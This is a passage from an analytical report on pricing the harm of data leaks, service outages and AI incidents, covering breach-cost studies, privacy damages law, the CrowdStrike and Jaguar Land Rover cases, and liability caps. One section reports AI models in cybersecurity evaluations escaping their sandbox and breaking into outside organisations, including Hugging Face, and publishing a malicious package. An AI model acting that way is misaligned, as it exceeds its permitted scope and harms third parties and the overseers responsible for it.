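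The curve is better than a flat average but still predicts the cost of a single breach poorly. The number of records explains only about 54% of the variation in cost. For one breach of a million records, Verizon's 95% range runs from $57,600 to $27.5 million.

The $1.26 million that Verizon labels "expected" is closer to a median. The top of the range is 22 times that figure, and the bottom is 1/22 of it, as happens when an analyst fits a line to logarithms. If the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, the mean is about $4.2 million, more than three times the median, because a few breaches cost far more than the rest.

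The same correction explains most of the gap between 58 cents and $201, because the two figures average breaches of different sizes. For a breach of 30,000 records, near the average size in IBM's Canadian sample, the curve implies a mean of about $32 a record, which is about 55 times the 58-cent figure. The remaining gap, about sixfold, comes from the different firms in the two samples and from "soft" costs that Ponemon counted and the insurance claims left out.

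The flat average is still inaccurate on more recent data. The research firm Cyentia, in *Exaggeration per record*, tested it on incidents from roughly the past 15 years, using only breaches within the size range of IBM's 2025 study. The estimate was off by at least 100% about 74% of the time, and by at least a factor of ten about 37% of the time.

Compared with errors like these, whether AI is involved changes the cost of a breach very little. IBM puts breaches in which attackers used AI at $6 million on average, 20% above the figure for all breaches. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, gives similar figures for attacks on AI systems themselves: $5.89 million for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that an AI system reads, and $6.07 million for extracting sensitive data from a model. But breaches of AI systems rose from 13% to 21%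 of all breaches in a year, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

### A fixed price per violation

Legislators can avoid measuring the loss by setting statutory damages, a sum per violation that a victim can claim without proving how much they lost. The Illinois biometric privacy law, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand or eye, sets the sum at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Victims can claim their actual damages instead if those are higher (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/20*).

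Illinois law fixed the damages for each privacy violation but left open how to count violations. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had employees scan their fingerprints at work, and in 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan could be a separate violation. Arnold & Porter (2023) report the company's estimate that damages for up to 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each. The court noted that trial judges could award less.

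In 2024 the legislature amended the law so that repeatedly collecting the same biometric data from the same person by the same method counts as a single violation, for which the person can recover at most once. The same rule applies to repeatedly disclosing the data to the same recipient. With one violation each, White Castle's 9,500 employees could claim at most $9.5 million for negligence or $47.5 million for recklessness. The amendment thus cut the potential damages by a factor of about 360 to 1,800 without changing the value anyone placed on a fingerprint.

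In April 2026 a federal appeals court held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the amendment also applies to cases already pending when it passed. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), the judges added that the statutory sums are maximums, so a court may award less or nothing. Illinois appeals courts had not yet addressed the question when Thompson Coburn, another law firm, reviewed the ruling.

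Victims who sue in US federal court must also show concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged people as possible matches for names on a government list that included terrorists. The Supreme Court held that people whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages, but those whose files had stayed inside the bureau could not, because they had suffered no concrete harm. Victims whose messages an AI agent posts publicly therefore probably have a better case than victims whose files were left publicly accessible but which no outsider is known to have opened. State courts apply their own rules on who may sue.

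### A hundred euros for lost control

European judges have to value the loss itself. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people claim compensation for "non-material" damage, meaning harm other than lost money. The law firm Heuking (2024) explains that the purpose is to compensate, not to deter or punish, so several infringements don't lead to a higher sum. When damages are counted per fingerprint scan, by contrast, each scan adds to the total.

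The leading German case began when strangers used Facebook's phone-number search to collect users' data. In April 2021, data from more than 500 million users appeared online, according to DLA Piper. One of those users asked for €1,000, and three courts reached different figures on the same facts about the leak. 2B Advice's *Facebook scraping* (2024) reports that a court in Bonn awarded him €250 and that the appeal court in Cologne then awarded him nothing, because it did not consider mere loss of control to be damage. In November 2024, the Federal Court of Justice disagreed and indicated that about €100 would be appropriate.

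That €100 is unusual because it covers only one item from the list at the start of this section. Many German courts had previously required proof of anxiety or fear (Noerr, *Federal Court of Justice judgment on non-material damage under the GDPR*, 2024), but the new ruling lets people claim without it. The €100 doesn't cover later fraud either. Taylor Wessing (2024) note that plaintiffs also won a declaration that they could be compensated for future damage. A victim who loses sleep or money should therefore be able to claim more than €100.

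The General Court of the EU awarded more for what looks like a smaller exposure. In *Bindl v. Commission* (2025), a man signed in to a European Commission service through Facebook, and personal data went to Meta, Facebook's owner, in the United States without the required safeguards. According to Arthur Cox, he asked for €400 for loss of control and €800 because the Commission had not respected his right of access to information. The court awarded the €400. Taylor Wessing note that it applied the parallel regulation for EU institutions rather than Article 82. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit against European Commission for alleged personal data transfers to third countries* lists the case as under appeal.

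It is hard to see why sending data to one company should warrant four times as much compensation as letting strangers publish it to everyone. The court may have awarded €400 because the claimant asked for that amount and was the only one before it, whereas the German judges knew that thousands of others were waiting.

Courts can award much more when the harm is more personal. In October 2025 the General Court ordered the Commission to pay €50,000 to a scientist after the EU's anti-fraud office included personal information about her in a press release, according to Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*. That is 500 times the German figure. Applying it to everyone in an ordinary leak would make no sense, but a leak of a million records could easily include a few people in a similar position, and an average per record would hide their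 larger losses.

### One million people

Suppose an AI agent that handles customer service for a company copies the records of one million people to a public web address. The records contain names, contact details, chat logs and voiceprints, which the company uses to recognize callers. The approaches above give these totals, with euros converted at the rate of about $1.06 that Insurance Journal's *Facebook Users Affected by Data Breach Eligible for Compensation* (2024) used:

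| Approach | What it prices | Per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon's flat average | Firm's insured losses | $0.58 | $0.58 million |
| Verizon's curve | Firm's insured losses | $1.26 | $1.3 million |
| Winegar and Sunstein, paying | A month of control | $5 | $5 million |
| Winegar and Sunstein, accepting | A month of control | $80 | $80 million |
| German scraping ruling | Loss of control | $106 | $106 million |
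| IBM's 2025 figure | Firm's wider costs | $160 | $160 million |
| *Bindl* | Loss of control and uncertainty | $422 | $422 million |
| Illinois law, negligent | Fixed sum | $1,000 | $1 billion |
| Illinois law, reckless | Fixed sum | $5,000 | $5 billion |

The highest total is about 8,600 times the lowest. Some rows deserve less weight than others. The IBM row goes against IBM's own advice about large breaches. The two survey rows multiply medians as if they were means, which probably makes their totals too low. The Illinois rows depend on the voiceprints, and they assume that the law covers all million people, that a court treats the agent's mistake as a violation by the company, and that the judge awards the maximum. The Verizon rows use prices from a decade ago, but adjusting for inflation would barely narrow the spread.

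The totals in the legal rows are also calculated as if every victim claimed compensation. If only 2% of the victims sued and each won €100, the company would pay about $2.1 million, even though all the victims together had lost $106 million by the court's measure.

Changing one thing at a time, starting from the lowest total, shows how much of the spread comes from measurement. Replacing the flat average with the mean implied by Verizon's curve multiplies the total by 7, from $0.58 million to about $4.2 million. This step corrects a bad measurement of the same loss. Moving from the firm's insured losses to the victims' loss of control, at the German rate, multiplies the total by 25. Replacing compensation with the Illinois sum for negligence multiplies it by 9, and treating the company as reckless multiplies it by another 5.

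The last three steps change what the figure is for. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, they account for nearly four-fifths of the spread, and the correction for measurement accounts for about a fifth. The split isn't exact, since nobody measured the €100 either. Using the €250 from Bonn instead would make the second step larger and the third smaller, but it wouldn't change their product or the overall split.

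The firm's $4.2 million loss and the victims' $106 million loss can be added because they fall on different people. The total is about $110 million, provided that the compensation the firm pays to victims is not also counted as a cost of the leak. Nearly all of that total comes from the price of control, much as non-use value dominated the estimates for Chesapeake Bay, so a better estimate of clean-up costs would hardly change it.

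Even if everyone agreed to price only loss of control, the estimates would still vary widely. Winegar and Sunstein's answers give $5 million if people have to buy their privacy for a month and $960 million if they already own it and the loss lasts a year. This 192-fold difference combines a factor of 16 from the choice of who owns the data and a factor of 12 from the choice of duration. A legislature could settle both choices, but it could less easily settle the remaining differences, such as the fourfold gap between the German ruling and *Bindl*, or the effect of describing one gift card before the other.

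Some of this uncertainty shrinks with time. Before a leak, a firm's clean-up cost could plausibly fall anywhere in Verizon's range, whose top is almost 480 times its bottom. A year or two later, the firm can mostly add up its bills. But victims never receive a bill for their loss of control, so a court valuing that loss ten years after the leak will know little more about its price than it would have on the first day.

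## What does a widespread disruption of services cost?

Many victims of an outage are businesses whose accounts show what they sold, which makes an outage look easier to price than a leak. Pricing it also requires estimating what they would have sold without the outage, and deciding whose losses count and when to stop counting.

Suppose card payments fail for a day in a town whose shops normally take $1 million. The cost of that day depends on where the analyst stops:

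| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| Sales the shops missed that day | $1,000,000 |
| Subtract $400,000 that people spend later in the week | $600,000 |
| Subtract $200,000 that people spend in the next town | $400,000 |
| Subtract the 60% that shops save on stock and other running costs | $160,000 |
| Add $60,000 of profit that the shops' suppliers lose | $220,000 |
| Add 10,000 hours of shoppers' wasted time at $10 an hour | $320,000 |
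| Value those hours at $30 instead | $520,000 |

Subtracting the money spent in the next town gives the right national total but understates the town's own loss. The table also leaves out safety, since somebody may go without insulin that night, and trust, since some shoppers will carry cash for months afterwards. A longer failure would also change the steps in the calculation. People can put off buying a sofa for a week, but restaurants mostly can't make up for missed dinners later.

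### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding planes and closing businesses. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) put the direct loss at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has some incentive to report large figures. The total is about 11% of these companies' combined average daily revenue, which seems plausible for an outage that hit a quarter of them.

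According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, the $5.4 billion consists of lost revenue and added expenses. That is close to the first row of the table above, so the figure may overstate what the companies themselves lost. It surely understates what the outage cost everybody, because it leaves out smaller firms, other countries, stranded passengers and at least one emergency phone line that went down. Parametrix also did not estimate the knock-on losses of firms that depend on the 500.

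Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) reports an average loss of $44 million "per Fortune 500 company", with a range from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. That average covers only the 124 companies that the outage affected. Averaged over all 499 companies, the $5.4 billion loss is about $11 million each. Multiplying $44 million by 499 would overstate the total as $22 billion.

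Insurers expected to pay far less than $5.4 billion. Parametrix put the insured loss at $0.54 to $1.08 billion, and CIO Dive reports a range of $0.4 to $1.5 billion from CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk. Parametrix calculated its range as 10% to 20% of its own $5.4 billion total, using a ratio from past studies, so an error that doubled the total would also double the insured loss estimate.

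The size of an insured loss depends more on the terms of the policy than on the harm done. If a policy starts paying once losses pass $20 million and pays at most $10 million, an airline that loses $143 million receives $10 million, and a manufacturer that loses $6 million receives nothing. Gorelick (2024) reports that the vast majority of the damage would go uninsured. CrowdStrike gave customers about $60 million in credits, which is roughly 1% of the Parametrix figure but doesn't contradict it, because the two figures measure different things.

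### Five weeks without cars

Hackers stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) on September 1, 2025, for about five weeks. At least four figures describe the damage:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £50 million a week | Losses during the shutdown, according to analysts |
| £108 million a week | Fixed costs and lost profit of JLR's UK operations |
| £559 million | JLR's loss for July to September, from all causes |
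| £1.9 billion | Losses across the UK economy, including suppliers |

The largest estimate comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the cost of cyber incidents. It includes lost business, emergency response, rebuilding computer systems and disruption to suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that more than 5,000 organisations suffered losses.

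Red Hot Cyber's *$2.5 billion* (2025) reports a figure of £108 million a week, which comes to £540 million over five weeks. So nearly three-quarters of the £1.9 billion must come from the slow restart, the suppliers and dealers, and the repairs. An estimate that covered only JLR during the shutdown would miss most of the total.

Counting fixed costs and lost profit avoids the overstatement in lost revenue, because

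lost revenue − costs avoided = fixed costs still owed + profit lost

JLR made nearly 5,000 fewer cars a week, so £108 million a week is about £21,600 a car. If the average car sold for £60,000 (an invented price), counting lost revenue instead would give about £300 million a week, almost three times as much.

Whether JLR can catch up matters as much. Five weeks of lost production is 25,000 cars. Suppose JLR later builds 15,000 of them on overtime, at an extra £2,000 each. It would recover £324 million and pay £30 million for the overtime, so its loss would fall from £540 million to £246 million. This is almost the same as the £250 million lost over five weeks at £50 million a week, the figure that Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* attributes to analysts. The match is a coincidence, because the example uses invented numbers, but an assumption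 about catching up could explain the whole gap between the two weekly figures.

The company's accounts don't establish what the attack cost. Bloomberg's *Jaguar Land Rover Slumps to £559 Million Loss on Cyberattack* (2025) attributes only part of the quarterly loss to the attack. But JLR had been making a profit, so its results worsened by more than £559 million. The company also expected a net cash outflow of up to £2.5 billion over the year, which is more than the estimated loss to the entire UK economy. Cash flow is a poor measure of loss, though, because it includes ordinary investment and depends on when bills fall due.

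The Cyber Monitoring Centre puts the loss from the Jaguar Land Rover hack at £1.6 to £2.1 billion, a narrow range. The estimate covers only the UK and assumes that full recovery would not come until January 2026, according to *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). Wells (2025) adds that the loss could be higher if the attack had badly damaged the systems that run factory machinery. The range therefore shows the uncertainty left after the analysts chose what to count, and that choice can affect the total more.

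The usual figure for NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, is $10 billion. Breached.Company, a marketing site and a weak source, repeats it as the global record for "damages". That is about four times the JLR figure, but it covers the whole world and the JLR figure covers one country. It is also unclear whether "damages" includes suppliers' losses or sales that companies made later, so the $10 billion is not a reliable benchmark.

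### An hour without electricity

Electricity regulators face the same choices but need a single number, the value of lost load. This is the loss from each megawatt-hour of electricity that customers wanted but did not get. A megawatt-hour runs a thousand homes for an hour if each draws one kilowatt. Analysts estimate the value of lost load from production data or surveys.

The production method divides the value firms add by the electricity they use. If a region's firms add $10 billion of value a year and use 2 million megawatt-hours, the value of lost load is $5,000 per megawatt-hour. This assumes that all work stops during a power cut and that nobody catches up later, so the figure is too high for many offices. It can be far too low for an aluminium smelter, where a long power cut can let the metal solidify and ruin the equipment. The smelter uses so much electricity per dollar of output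 that the formula gives it one of the lowest values. Households sell nothing, so analysts price their lost leisure instead, usually based on wages.

Surveys can include discomfort and fear, but they again produce a gap between what people would pay to avoid a loss and what they would accept as compensation for it. Suppose a household that uses one kilowatt-hour in an hour would pay $2 to avoid an hour-long power cut but would want $10 to accept one. Its value of lost load is then $2,000 or $10,000 per megawatt-hour. These figures are invented, but the fivefold gap is smaller than the average that Horowitz and McConnell found across all goods. The answers should also vary with the time of day, the season and whether the household gets a warning.

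Regulators use the number to decide, among other things, how much spare capacity customers should pay for. Each extra megawatt of backup prevents one megawatt-hour of losses in every hour of shortage. It is worth having as long as

hours of shortage a year × value of lost load > yearly cost of the backup

If a megawatt of backup costs $60,000 a year, a value of $10,000 per megawatt-hour justifies adding more until shortages fall to 6 hours a year. The threshold is 12 hours at $5,000 and 30 hours at $2,000, so the choice of value directly affects how long people go without power.

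A fixed number is still useful here because it applies to many small power cuts, so errors about particular customers partly cancel, and because the regulator can revise it. Everyone also agrees on the quantity of electricity, because it is metered. But these advantages don't help a court decide what one household lost when its freezer thawed, or help anyone estimate what a month-long blackout would cost.

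### A trillion-dollar scenario

For disasters that haven't happened, there are no accounts to consult afterwards. Lloyd’s (2023), the London insurance marketplace, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model a cyberattack on a major payment system. The headline estimate is a loss of $3.5 trillion in world output over five years. It is an average of three versions of the attack, weighted by how likely the modellers thought each was:

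| Version | Chance | Five-year loss | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion | 52% |
| Severe | 0.50% | $9 to $10 trillion | 34% |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion | 14% |

Lloyd's puts the expected loss, the sum of each loss times its probability, at $140 billion. The middle loss in the table is derived from the other numbers. The $3.5 trillion figure is closer to the loss in the mildest version than to the other losses because that version has 84% of the total probability.

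The chances are hard to interpret because Lloyd's describes them in two incompatible ways. It says they cover the next five years, but it also calls the major attack, which has a 3.32% chance, a 1-in-30-year event. That label fits only if 3.32% is the chance in a single year. A 3.32% chance over five years would make the attack roughly a 1-in-150-year event. If the chances are annual, the expected loss over five years is about $700 billion, five times the published figure.

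Nobody can check the chance of the extreme version against experience either. Raising it from 0.12% to 0.5%, still only 1 in 200, would add about $61 billion to the $140 billion. Lloyd's acknowledges in *Counting the economic cost* that there are few precedents and that both the cost and the frequency are hard to model.

The size of the loss depends on how far the damage spreads and how long it lasts. The model includes secondary disruption across industries and supply chains, lower productivity and weaker consumer confidence, and it has the world economy recovering fully by the third year. A rough way to see the effect of duration is to suppose that output drops at once and then recovers in a straight line:

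loss = ½ × initial drop × years to recover

With the same initial drop, a recovery that took five years instead of three would raise $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion.

How far the damage spreads depends on how much software the payment companies share. Lloyd's notes that most of them run their own software and have few common dependencies, so an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to bring down the system. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* adds that British government research also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely. AI agents that find software flaws quickly may have weakened Lloyd's argument since 2023. If payment companies come to rely on the same few AI models, they will also share more dependencies than Lloyd's assumed.

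The $3.5 trillion figure measures output, so it leaves out wasted time, fear and illness, and counts computer repairs as production. It is best read as the result of assumptions about contagion and recovery, which are probably more useful for planning than the total.

### The AI intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data and services were unaffected.

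The two dollar figures in circulation do not measure what Hugging Face lost. One is the cost of OpenAI's investigation, which used 3 million hours of processor time. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, asked three experts, who valued this time at $4 to $15 million depending on the type of chip, with about $7 million a safe guess. OpenAI may have taken the processors from its research budget without spending anything extra, in which case the cost would be the value of the research it gave up.

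Even this simple figure depends on whether the analyst uses what the computing costs OpenAI or what customers pay for it. The experts estimated OpenAI's cost. OpenAI reportedly earns a 70% margin when it sells computing to customers, so its cost would be 30% of the price, and the same hours would come to between $13 million and $50 million at customer prices.

The other figure, $100 million, is the value of the computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide so that the platform's users could build cyber defences (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). OpenAI had not agreed by late July. Because the sum is what he wanted for future defence, it would be a mistake to enter it in a database as the cost of the breach.

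Hugging Face's actual clean-up included rebuilding servers, replacing credentials and hiring outside investigators, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). All of these have market prices, but the company does not seem to have published a total. A public interest law group has since sued OpenAI over the intrusion (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026), so lawyers may eventually argue over the total.

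Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives no loss figure, and it isn't obvious what quantity an analyst would multiply by a unit cost to estimate one. In one incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In the third, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets and then compromised one company.

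The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. A method that counts interrupted business would therefore probably value their loss at close to zero until Anthropic told them and they had to start paying people to investigate, even though their systems were no safer before then. For intrusions like these, measurable costs begin when someone discovers the intrusion, so one that nobody discovers has no measurable cost.

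### The autumn attacks

Criminals using AI caused much wider disruption in the autumn, but nobody seems to have published a total cost for their attacks. Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports more incidents among businesses but doesn't put a value on each one. Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*, covers an insurer's projection that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums.

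Adding up the losses from individual attacks would not be simple either. *AI Sharpens Cat-and-Mouse Hacking Battle as Companies Strengthen Defenses* (Sterling, Rhodes and Ersen, 2026) covers attacks ranging from hacked supermarket fridges to a record cryptocurrency theft at the exchange Binance. Spoiled food is a loss to the whole economy, but stolen cryptocurrency, like a fine, is transferred rather than destroyed, so it belongs only in a total of victims' losses. A sum that included both would mostly reflect the theft.

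The surge in attacks adds a cost that would not appear in any single victim's estimate. When response firms are full, victims wait longer for help, so the number of victims affects how long each of them is down. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) describes how the Israeli security firm Sygnia hit its limit in late October.

Suppose response firms can restore 100 companies a week. If hackers hit 100 companies at once, each is down for a week, for a total of 100 company-weeks. If they hit 300, the first hundred are down for one week, the next for two and the last for three, which makes 600 company-weeks, or six times the loss with three times as many victims. Multiplying the number of victims by the average cost of an ordinary breach would miss half the loss.

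### When one model fails for everyone

A failure of a widely used AI model would resemble the CrowdStrike outage, since many firms would lose the same tool at once, but the $5.4 billion figure for CrowdStrike can't simply be applied to it. Parametrix warns insurers against relying on CrowdStrike alone even to model failures at cloud providers, because different firms are exposed. Hospitals, for example, suffered badly from CrowdStrike but are less exposed to cloud outages.

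Parametrix's monitoring suggests a way to measure the quantity. Of the more than 6,000 technology companies it tracks, about 300 report some interruption on a normal workday. On the day of the CrowdStrike outage, 700 did, so the outage probably caused about 400 of the interruptions. The share of reporting companies that called their problem critical rose from 18% to 39%, or from about 54 companies to 273. Counting only the excess over a normal day avoids attributing unrelated problems to the outage.

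For an AI model, the provider's logs would show how many requests failed and for how long. A request is a much worse unit than a megawatt-hour, though, because one might ask for a joke and another might instruct a hospital's scheduling system. Someone would also have to record whether users waited, did the work by hand, switched to another model or gave up.

A model that keeps running but gives wrong answers is harder to deal with, because its users don't know that anything has failed and the loss grows until someone notices. Suppose a faulty update miscodes invoices for three weeks at 10,000 firms, each of which processes 400 invoices in that time. Checking all 4 million at $5 each costs $20 million, even if only 1% are wrong. The firms could count the invoices exactly from their logs, but they couldn't use the logs to determine how many late payments or lost customers the errors caused.

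Firms could measure their dependence in advance by switching a model off for an afternoon in some randomly chosen offices and comparing the work done there with the work done elsewhere. This would be better evidence than a survey, but it could understate the loss from a widespread outage, because an office in a drill can switch to a rival model that has plenty of spare capacity. Suppose 1,000 firms would each lose $10,000 an hour with no model and only $1,000 after switching. Adding up the results of drills run at one firm at a time would give a total loss of $1 million an hour. If all 1,000 firms lost their model together and the rival had room for only 200 of them, the loss would be $8.2 million an hour.

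## Can such figures set a liability cap or a damage threshold?

A court applying a cap or a threshold sometimes only needs to know whether a loss falls above or below it, so a rough estimate could be enough. This is mostly true for caps, although victims bear any loss above the cap. But a threshold can make a disputed estimate matter more than it would in an ordinary lawsuit.

### One leak at $0.4 billion and $2 billion

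Suppose an AI agent posts the private messages of 5 million people online, and a court prices their loss of control at $80 per person per month, the median that Winegar and Sunstein's respondents wanted for access to their data. The total is $0.4 billion if the loss lasts one month and $2 billion if it lasts five. Both durations are defensible, and nobody can observe how long the loss actually lasts.

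With harm H and cap C, the company responsible for the agent owes

payment = the smaller of H and C

which gives these results in billions of dollars:

| Cap | Company pays if H is 0.4 | Company pays if H is 2 | Victims go without if H is 0.4 | Victims go without if H is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

Under the lowest cap, the company pays the same amount whichever expert is right, so it has no reason to argue about duration. The victims bear the uncertainty instead, because their uncompensated loss is 17 times as large under one valuation as under the other.

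The cap also affects which precautions the company takes. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of the leak from 2% to 1%. If the harm is $2 billion, the safeguard prevents $20 million of expected harm a year and is worth buying. A company with a $1 billion cap would still buy it, because its expected payments fall by $10 million a year. With a $0.3 billion cap, they fall by only $3 million, so the company saves money by not buying the safeguard. If the harm is instead $0.4 billion, the safeguard prevents only $4 million of expected harm a year and isn't worth buying under any cap. The low cap therefore distorts this decision only if the high valuation is right, and once the cap is in place, nobody has much reason to find out whether that valuation is right.

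A cap also weakens the incentive to limit the damage once something has gone wrong. If the company ended the loss after three months instead of five, the victims would be $0.8 billion better off, but under a $1 billion cap the company would save nothing.

Now suppose there is no cap but a threshold of $1 billion. Below it, victims have to prove that the company was negligent, and they succeed 30% of the time. Above it, the company is strictly liable, meaning it pays however careful it was. If the court values the leak at $0.4 billion, the company's expected payment is $0.12 billion. If the court values it at $2 billion, the company pays the full $2 billion, so a fivefold difference in valuation leads to an almost 17-fold difference in expected payment.

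At the threshold, one extra dollar of harm raises the expected payment from $0.3 billion to $1 billion. The whole case would depend on whether the loss of control lasted more or less than two and a half months, and both sides could justify spending enormous sums on experts to argue the point.

When an estimate is far enough from a damage threshold, errors don't change which side of it the loss falls on. But if an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 6.7 in either direction, as with the three uncertain terms multiplied together earlier, a loss estimated at between about $150 million and $6.7 billion could be above or below a $1 billion threshold. The headline estimates for the CrowdStrike outage and the Jaguar Land Rover hack are both in that range.

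### Halfway between nothing and everything

Estimates of harm could still matter when legislators choose the cap. The Price-Anderson Act, which since 1957 has limited what the US nuclear industry owes for an accident, is a good test of this because Congress had an estimate.

The original limit was $560 million. A memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library breaks this down into $500 million from the government and the $60 million of private insurance available in 1957. *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* (Johnson, 1990) reports that the congressional staff director James Ramey proposed the $500 million as a "cut it down the middle" compromise between people in the industry who wanted unlimited government cover and members of Congress who wanted none. There is no midpoint between zero and unlimited cover, so this reasoning would have supported almost any number.

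The estimate of harm came from a 1957 Atomic Energy Commission report. According to Welch's *Limiting Liability* (1986), the report's figures for a large accident were $7 billion in property damage, 3,400 deaths and 43,000 serious injuries. The property damage alone was 12.5 times the limit. Welch worked for a consumer advocacy group and opposed the Act, but she credits one of its sponsors, Senator Clinton Anderson, with the explanation that the drafters wanted a figure that would solve the industry's problem and not "frighten the country or Congress to death".

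By 1986 the limit had risen only to $660 million, or about $170 million in 1957 dollars, because US consumer prices had roughly quadrupled since then. Welch cites an internal government study that put the property damage from a serious accident at the Three Mile Island plant at $16.8 billion within 20 miles. Under the limit, a family with a $50,000 house would have received about $2,000. She also cites studies of a worst-case accident near New York City that put the damage at more than $300 billion. Victims of that accident would have received about a fifth of a cent on the dollar, less than the few cents Welch writes that they would get.

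That year a House committee agreed to raise the limit to $6.5 billion, as a compromise between proposals for $2 billion and $8 billion. Today the limit depends on the number of reactors, the private insurance available and inflation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains. After an accident, every reactor owner has to contribute. An earlier version of the report, the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act*, puts the maximum contribution at $165.9 million per reactor and the total at about $16.1 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the private insurance as $500 million. The limit is therefore roughly

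$500 million + number of reactors × $165.9 million

which matches the total if there are about 94 reactors. If ten of them closed, the limit would fall by about $1.7 billion, though an accident at any of the others would do as much damage as before.

Estimated harm has had little visible influence on any of these figures. The 1957 estimate, though very rough, was enough to show that the cap would not cover a large accident. Even if it was 6.7 times too high, the property damage would still have been about $1 billion, nearly twice the limit. Congress set the cap at that level anyway. So far the gap has not deprived anyone of compensation, since Johnson puts the total compensated losses from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island at about $28 million.

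### Two European caps

The EU's 1985 product liability directive made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It allowed each member state to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. Germany used the option and set its cap at €85 million. The preamble justified the option by the countries' differing legal traditions and required a cap high enough to protect consumers adequately, but it gave no estimate of what a defect might cost. The €70 million minimum looks like the result of bargaining between governments. It would provide €70,000 each for 1,000 victims, which may be reasonable for many injuries, but only €700 each for 100,000 victims.

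In 2020 the European Parliament proposed liability caps for high-risk AI systems. An operator would have owed at most €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm. Immaterial harm would have counted only if it led to a verifiable economic loss, which excludes most of the harm from a leak of private messages. If the total owed to several victims of the same operation of a system exceeded the maximum, each would have received less. On this reading, 5 million people with leaked messages and provable financial losses would have shared €1 million, or 20 cents each.

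The Parliament's first draft, published in April 2020, capped compensation for death or injury at €10 million. By October the cap had fallen to €2 million. Nothing people learned about AI accidents in those six months seems to justify the change, so this cap too probably came from bargaining, and perhaps from a wish to keep insurance affordable.

The European Commission did not adopt the caps. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) treats the failed directive and the reform of product liability as signs that European lawmakers recognise a gap in the law on AI harm.

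### No cap, but fewer losses

The product liability reform did pass. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) repeals the 1985 law, covers software, including AI systems, and drops the optional cap. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law (EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*). Older products stay under the old rules, so Germany's cap will still matter for some years.

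Liability is now unlimited, but only for some losses. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists three:

- Death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health.
- Damage to property, or its destruction.
- Destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes.

The list does not include the exposure of data. In the hypothetical attack on the licensing office, the office used the data in the corrupted portal professionally, so that loss would not count. The 100,000 people whose messages the agent posted could claim only if they developed a medically recognisable illness. Someone who lay awake for a month would probably get nothing under this directive. Under the preamble, privacy infringements and purely financial losses also don't create liability by themselves, which rules out most of what an outage costs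 businesses.

For these losses, the directive has the same effect as a cap of zero. Victims of a leak can still claim compensation under the GDPR, for which German judges have suggested about €100 for loss of control over personal data. The EU's abolition of its liability cap helps mainly with losses that were already the easiest to price.

### A billion dollars of property

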